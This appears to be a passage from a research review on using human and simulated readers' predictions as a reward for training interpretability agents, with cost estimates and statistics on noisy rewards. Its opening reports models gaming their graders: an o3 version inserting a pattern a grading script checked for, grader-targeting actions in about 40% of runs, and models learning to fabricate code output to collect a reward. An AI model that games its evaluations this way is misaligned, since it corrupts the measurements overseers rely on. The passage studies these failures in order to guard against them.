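| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was much more sensitive to the grader's supposed preferences. Across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader on style, such as which quotation marks to use, also grew on average during training, though the trend varied between evaluations. In another experiment, teaching the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 points.

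Some models looked for the grader without any such documents. One o3 version found a grading script that checked for a certain pattern, and added that pattern to its code even though the pattern had nothing to do with the task. On evaluations designed to reveal this behaviour, two o3 versions took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42% of runs. An interpretability agent would have similar opportunities if it could find the test items, the simulated reader or records of earlier scores, so experimenters should keep all of these out of its reach.

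None of these experiments involved writing explanations. The o3 versions had no safety training, and the researchers limit their claims to the coding tasks they tested. The results show that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to what it believes will be rewarded, but they don't show how often an agent rewarded for improving readers' predictions would cheat.

Cheating may be hard to remove once it has begun. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model which correctly anticipates its grader earns a high reward, so training cannot penalise the strategy itself. If developers penalise one exploit, the model may learn only that this exploit no longer earns reward. Developers would therefore do better to fix known flaws in the reward before training starts. They could also keep a separate test, with human readers and new kinds of items, and never use its results as a reward,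 since that would stop it being an independent check. If the agent's reward rises during training while its explanations do no better on the separate test, developers should stop and look for a flaw they have missed.

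## The cost and noise of using people's predictions as a reward

Several safeguards against reward hacking depend on human readers, who are slow, expensive and inconsistent. One research group has used people's answers to guide a search for an understandable model, but on a much smaller scale than an interpretability agent would need.

### Choosing a model with ten small user studies

In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018) looked for decision trees that were both accurate and easy to follow. A decision tree reaches its output through a series of questions about the input. The researchers trained 500 trees on each dataset and considered only those that met an accuracy threshold of 95% for telling edible mushrooms from poisonous ones and 80% for predicting incomes from census records.

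Participants saw a tree and a list of feature values, and worked out what the tree would predict. This is forward simulation with the whole model in view, so people were usually right. The researchers therefore scored each tree by the average time people needed instead of their accuracy, with shorter times scoring higher.

To avoid running a user study for every tree, the researchers used a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimated the response time for each untested tree from the times for similar trees. It also gave an uncertainty for each estimate. The next tree to test was the one with the lowest value of:

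estimated time − uncertainty

Suppose one tree has an estimate of 20 seconds with an uncertainty of 2, and another has an estimate of 22 seconds with an uncertainty of 8. Subtracting the uncertainty from each estimate gives 18 and 14, so people test the second tree, which looks slightly slower but could turn out to be much faster.

Seven machine learning researchers took part in the census search and nine in the mushroom search. Each person answered eight questions about each of ten trees, for about 560 answers in the census search and 720 in the mushroom search. Response times fell as the searches went on, but with so few participants the differences were not statistically significant. Practice might also have made people faster, though one person who took the same quiz ten times improved by only about two seconds. The mushroom search ended with a tree that had few nodes and short paths,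 and the census search with one that used few features, so no single measure of simplicity would have worked for both.

A pilot on Mechanical Turk was less successful. Participants received $2 for 16 questions, and different people tested each of two trees. Average response times were 31.6 and 30.9 seconds, with standard errors of 2 to 3 seconds, so the difference between the trees was too small to detect. Lage and colleagues estimated that a full search with samples of this size would cost about $1,000, and decided that Turk workers' answers varied too much for the search to be worth that cost.

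They also ran simulations in which one automatic measure of simplicity stood in for people's true preferences. Estimating that measure from a small sample of inputs often identified better models than calculating a different measure precisely. This is the main argument for paying for human answers, even noisy ones, when a simulated reader may be measuring something else.

The same method could help developers choose among a few dozen versions of an interpretability agent's instructions. Training the agent this way is harder, because it produces new explanations at every update and each one needs a score.

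### How many answers a small gain requires

Suppose that readers predict a target model correctly 65% of the time without an explanation and 70% of the time with one. To have an 80% chance of detecting this gain at the usual .05 threshold, an experimenter needs this many answers in each group:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.65 × 0.35 + 0.70 × 0.30) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,400

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The required number of answers is proportional to the inverse square of the gain, so detecting a 2-point gain, like the one Hong and Roth measured, takes about 8,800 answers per group. Hase and Bansal had far fewer answers for each comparison, which is why their intervals were so wide.

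A training reward usually has to come from far fewer answers. If 20 readers each make one prediction with an explanation, and each has a 65% chance of being right, the standard error of the score is:

√(0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.11, or 11 percentage points

If two explanations have true scores of 65% and 70%, and each is scored on 20 answers, the better one will score higher about 57% of the time, score lower about 31% of the time, and tie otherwise.

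These calculations assume that the answers are independent. Twenty answers from one person provide less information than twenty from different people, because some people are better at the task than others.

### Random errors cancel, shared errors do not

Reinforcement learning can use such unreliable scores because it combines many comparisons. Suppose an agent sometimes mentions exceptions to the rules it gives, and this raises readers' accuracy by 5 points. After 70 explanations with exceptions and 70 without, each scored by 20 readers, there are 1,400 answers for each kind of explanation. Training has pushed the agent in both directions many times, but on average slightly more strongly towards mentioning exceptions.

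Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of training with faulty rewards. When errors are random, the average training signal shrinks by a factor of:

J = 1 − share of bad outputs rewarded − share of good outputs not rewarded

Learning should go in the right direction as long as J is above zero. In one cited study, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of maths questions, so J was 1 − 0.4 − 0.4, or 0.2. The model still reached 72% on a standard test, compared with 76% when every reward was correct.

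One reader's prediction is a much weaker signal. If a good explanation leads to a correct prediction 70% of the time and a poor one 65% of the time, then J is 1 − 0.65 − 0.30 = 0.05, the difference between the two rates. A signal a quarter as strong as the one in the maths study needs about sixteen times as many answers for the same precision. Models also differ in how much noise they tolerate. Gupta and Joshi describe a Llama model whose training collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were reversed, and note that random errors can lower final performance when the training budget is fixed.

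Reward errors that depend on what the output says are more dangerous than random ones. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. When they added moderate random errors to the reward, the models learned more slowly but ended up about as accurate. They then rewarded any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it at the start of mostly correct working, and its accuracy stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", the model learned to write code and make up its output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. The share of wrong answers rewarded at the start did not predict the damage, since even a rare error can become common once the model learns to trigger it.

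People's shared misunderstandings could have the same effect. If most readers misread a certain kind of chart, or trust a number because it looks precise, every explanation with that feature gets a distorted score. Recruiting more readers would make the scores more precise but would not remove the distortion.

The size of this problem depends on how strongly readers' errors are correlated. If the correlation between any two readers is c, then k readers are worth:

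effective number of readers = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × c)

With a correlation of 0.1 between readers, 20 readers are worth about 7 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 11 points to 18. Even an unlimited number of readers would be worth no more than 10 independent ones. Some of this correlation does no harm if candidate explanations are compared on the same test items, because a difficult item lowers all their scores. The comparison still doesn't remove the effect of a misleading explanation.

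Language models share more of their errors than people do. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. The corresponding figure for people ranged from 4.0 to 5.8 across three datasets, in which the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer.

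### What 500 updates would cost

For a rough estimate, suppose each update uses 8 behaviours of the target model. The agent writes 8 candidate explanations of each, and people make 20 predictions using each explanation. This makes 64 explanations and 1,280 predictions per update, or 640,000 predictions over 500 updates.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, paid survey participants $15 an hour. At that wage, one minute spent reading an explanation and making a prediction costs 25 cents. The table compares this with the cost per prediction for specialists, who earn an assumed $100 an hour and take three minutes, and for a simulated reader, assumed to cost a tenth of a cent.

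| | Crowd workers | Specialists | Simulated reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prediction | $0.25 | $5 | $0.001 |
| One explanation (20 predictions) | $5 | $100 | $0.02 |
| One update (64 explanations) | $320 | $6,400 | $1.28 |
| 500 updates | $160,000 | $3.2 million | $640 |

The table leaves out recruitment fees, rejected answers and the cost of running the agent. Even crowd workers would cost more than the research they judge, since a CHIVE investigation costs $1 to $2. The simulated reader is 250 times cheaper, and ConSim's tests suggest that a small model could cost even less.

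A large AI company could afford $160,000, but the delay might be a bigger obstacle. The predictions would take about 10,700 hours of people's time, and each update would have to wait until readers had made theirs. If it took a day to collect 1,280 good answers for each update, training would last more than 16 months.

Shu and colleagues trained hints for spotting AI-written text, using about 1,130 texts three times each and scoring eight candidate hints each time, for a total of about 27,000 hints. Scoring each hint with twenty human answers would have required about 540,000 answers. They had collected 21,263 human answers in four months, so at that rate it would have taken more than eight years.

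### Readers who learn, tire or ask a chatbot

In the final test by Shu and colleagues, people learned the right answer after every judgement and became slightly more accurate as they went on. The estimated effect would raise a reader's accuracy from 60% to about 65% over 25 judgements, which is as large as the gain an experimenter might be trying to detect. If the same people read explanations throughout training, the agent could seem to improve when only its readers had. They might also learn to predict the target model without any explanation, as people did when Chandrasekaran and colleagues gave them feedback.

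What readers learn along the way does not distort the comparison between candidates if readers with similar experience see all of them. The experimenters could also withhold feedback and bring in new readers regularly, but new readers need training and vary more. Lage and colleagues got more consistent results by having the same people test every tree.

Fatigue limits how much each reader can do. Shu and colleagues let volunteers stop whenever they liked, and the volunteers made fewer than nine judgements each on average. At that rate, 640,000 predictions would require more than 70,000 people. Paid readers would probably each do more, though perhaps less carefully towards the end.

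The predictors' expertise affects what the agent learns as well as what the reward costs. An agent trained on crowd workers may learn to explain things developers already know and leave out details they could use. Lage and colleagues recommend running such studies with the people who will use the models, partly because those users are likely to be more patient.

Some online participants also let AI answer for them. In a survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin flagged participants who admitted using AI or whose copying and pasting suggested it. These were 8% of participants on Prolific, a recruitment platform for researchers, and 84% on Mechanical Turk. When they asked Prolific participants not to use AI, they found no sign that anyone did. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk seemed to reduce AI use, but 29% of participants then gave irrelevant or one-word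 answers.

In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers reported seeing AI-generated ones, and the survey describes many of the usual safeguards as easy to get round. These safeguards depend mostly on written answers, and a "yes" or "no" click leaves much less evidence. The survey also came before AI agents that can operate a browser were widely available. If readers pass the explanation to a chatbot, the experimenter pays human wages for the chatbot's predictions. Supervised sessions would prevent this but cost more.

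### Cheaper ways to use human readers

Four designs would need fewer human answers. The table estimates their cost for the same 500 updates, at 25 cents per answer.

| Design | Human answers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| People score every explanation | 640,000 | $160,000 |
| People test only the finished agent | 2,800 | $700 |
| A learned model of human readers, refreshed ten times | 41,000 | $10,250 |
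| Simulated answers make human scores more precise | 568,000 | $142,000 |
| People score the fifth of explanations on which simulated readers disagree | 128,000 | $32,000 |

**People as final examiners.** Developers could train the agent with a simulated reader and then compare two groups of 1,400 human answers, one with explanations and one without. Malladi and Srivastava ended with a human test of OPeX, and Shu and colleagues ended by testing their hints on 693 participants. With this approach, however, people have no influence on training. If the explanations fail, the developers find out only after paying for the human test, and they may not learn from it what to change.

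Such failures are likely if the simulated reader responds to explanations that don't help people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska et al., 2026) reviews attempts to replace participants with language models. In the largest comparison it describes, which covered 156 published experiments, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. But they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people.

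The small networks that Shu and colleagues trained on human judgements are the closest existing example of a learned model of human readers. To test whether the human data mattered, the researchers repeated the procedure with judgements from a language model told to act as a participant. People who saw the resulting hints were right 55.1% of the time, compared with 63.7% for hints trained on human data (p = .001). The language model was a poor substitute because it was too good at the task, identifying 76% of the original texts correctly when people had done little better than guessing.

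This is good evidence that a modest amount of human data can improve a reward, at least for this task. At 25 cents each, the human judgements would have cost about $5,300. However, the networks stayed fixed during training, so the explainer could have learned to exploit their mistakes. As a partial remedy, the blog post *Model explanations should be pragmatic, with RSA and RL* proposes training the explainer against a fixed model of human readers while penalising it for moving too far from explanations that people write. The post reports no experiment, and the penalty could also stop the explainer from finding better ways to explain.

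The alternative is to collect human answers on the agent's newest explanations and retrain the stand-in. The table allows for 2,000 new answers after every 50 updates, which may be too few. According to Gupta and Joshi, when Egashira and colleagues replaced their faulty reward with a perfect one at every tenth step, the model no longer stopped improving too early. Preventing a collapse took a perfect reward at every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger word. Having people score every second update of the agent's training would cost $80,000. A retrained stand-in might need less human scoring, because it would apply what it learned to the updates in between, but these experiments did not test that.

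**Statistical correction.** Experimenters can also combine a small set of human answers with a large set of simulated ones, without assuming that the two are interchangeable. *Prediction-powered inference*, one of the methods that Hullman and colleagues describe, estimates people's accuracy as:

people's accuracy − λ × (simulated accuracy on the same items − simulated accuracy on many more items)

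Suppose people are right on 62% of 400 items. The simulated reader is right on 75% of those items but only 71% of 10,000 similar ones, which suggests that the 400 items were slightly easier than average. If λ is 0.5, the corrected estimate is 62 − 0.5 × (75 − 71), or 60%. The simulated reader can be more accurate than people without biasing the estimate, because its advantage cancels out in the subtraction. The method sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so λ is close to zero when the simulated reader's answers are unrelated to people's.

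So far the savings have been small. Hullman and colleagues report that adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas made the data as informative as at most 11,275 human decisions. In two social surveys, the improvement was at most 14%. The figure in the table assumes a similar saving. Better models may help, but people's answers are partly unpredictable, which limits what any model can add. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) similarly uses models' predictions to reduce chance variation in trials without biasing the results.

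The correction works better for measuring an agent's average performance than for scoring single explanations, because 20 human answers are too few to estimate the simulated reader's error on one explanation. It also requires human answers that were not used to train or update the simulated reader.

Asking people only about the explanations that simulated readers disagree on would direct their time to cases where the simulated score is clearly uncertain. Gupta and Joshi mention a study that gives some support for choosing cases this way. In that study, a model was learning from its own majority answers. Supplying correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented a collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they picked them at random.

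This design's weakness is that simulated readers can agree on a wrong answer, and people would never see those cases. Kohli's nine models gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and about 29 of those answers were wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, they would have agreed on almost no wrong answers.

A more varied panel would help. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from the same company. Six leading models were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding five open-weight models raised this to 3.8. The models judged which of two responses was better rather than predicting a target model, so the numbers may differ for simulated readers.

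The explanations that people check during training should therefore include some on which the simulated readers agree. Twenty answers about one explanation would be too few to show whether it was misleading. But 20 answers about each of 70 explanations would cost $350 and measure people's average accuracy to within about 2.5 points, which is precise enough to show whether the simulated scores are much too high.
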